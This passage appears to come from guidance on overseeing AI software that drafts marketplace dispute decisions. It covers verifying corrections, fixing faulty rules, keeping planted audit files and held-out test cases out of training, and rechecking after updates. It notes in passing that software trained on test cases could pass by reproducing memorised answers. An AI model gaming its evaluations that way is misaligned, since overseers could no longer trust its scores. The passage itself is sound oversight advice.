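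Only corrections that someone has independently confirmed should go back into the system, and that person should record the cause of each error. If the software misread one photograph when drafting a decision, the developers can add the case to its training examples. If its drafts repeatedly count a delivery scan as proof of delivery, someone has to change the rule, and the marketplace should search its closed files for other buyers who lost because of it. If two reviewers disagree about whether a bag was "large", the policy needs clarifying, because training the software on either answer would in effect set a policy that nobody had chosen.

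The developers should never train the software on the planted files, or on audited cases reserved for the next test, since it could then score well by reproducing answers from its training data. They also need to repeat the checks after each substantial update, because a new version may make fewer of the errors that reviewers have learned to spot and more errors that are unfamiliar to them.
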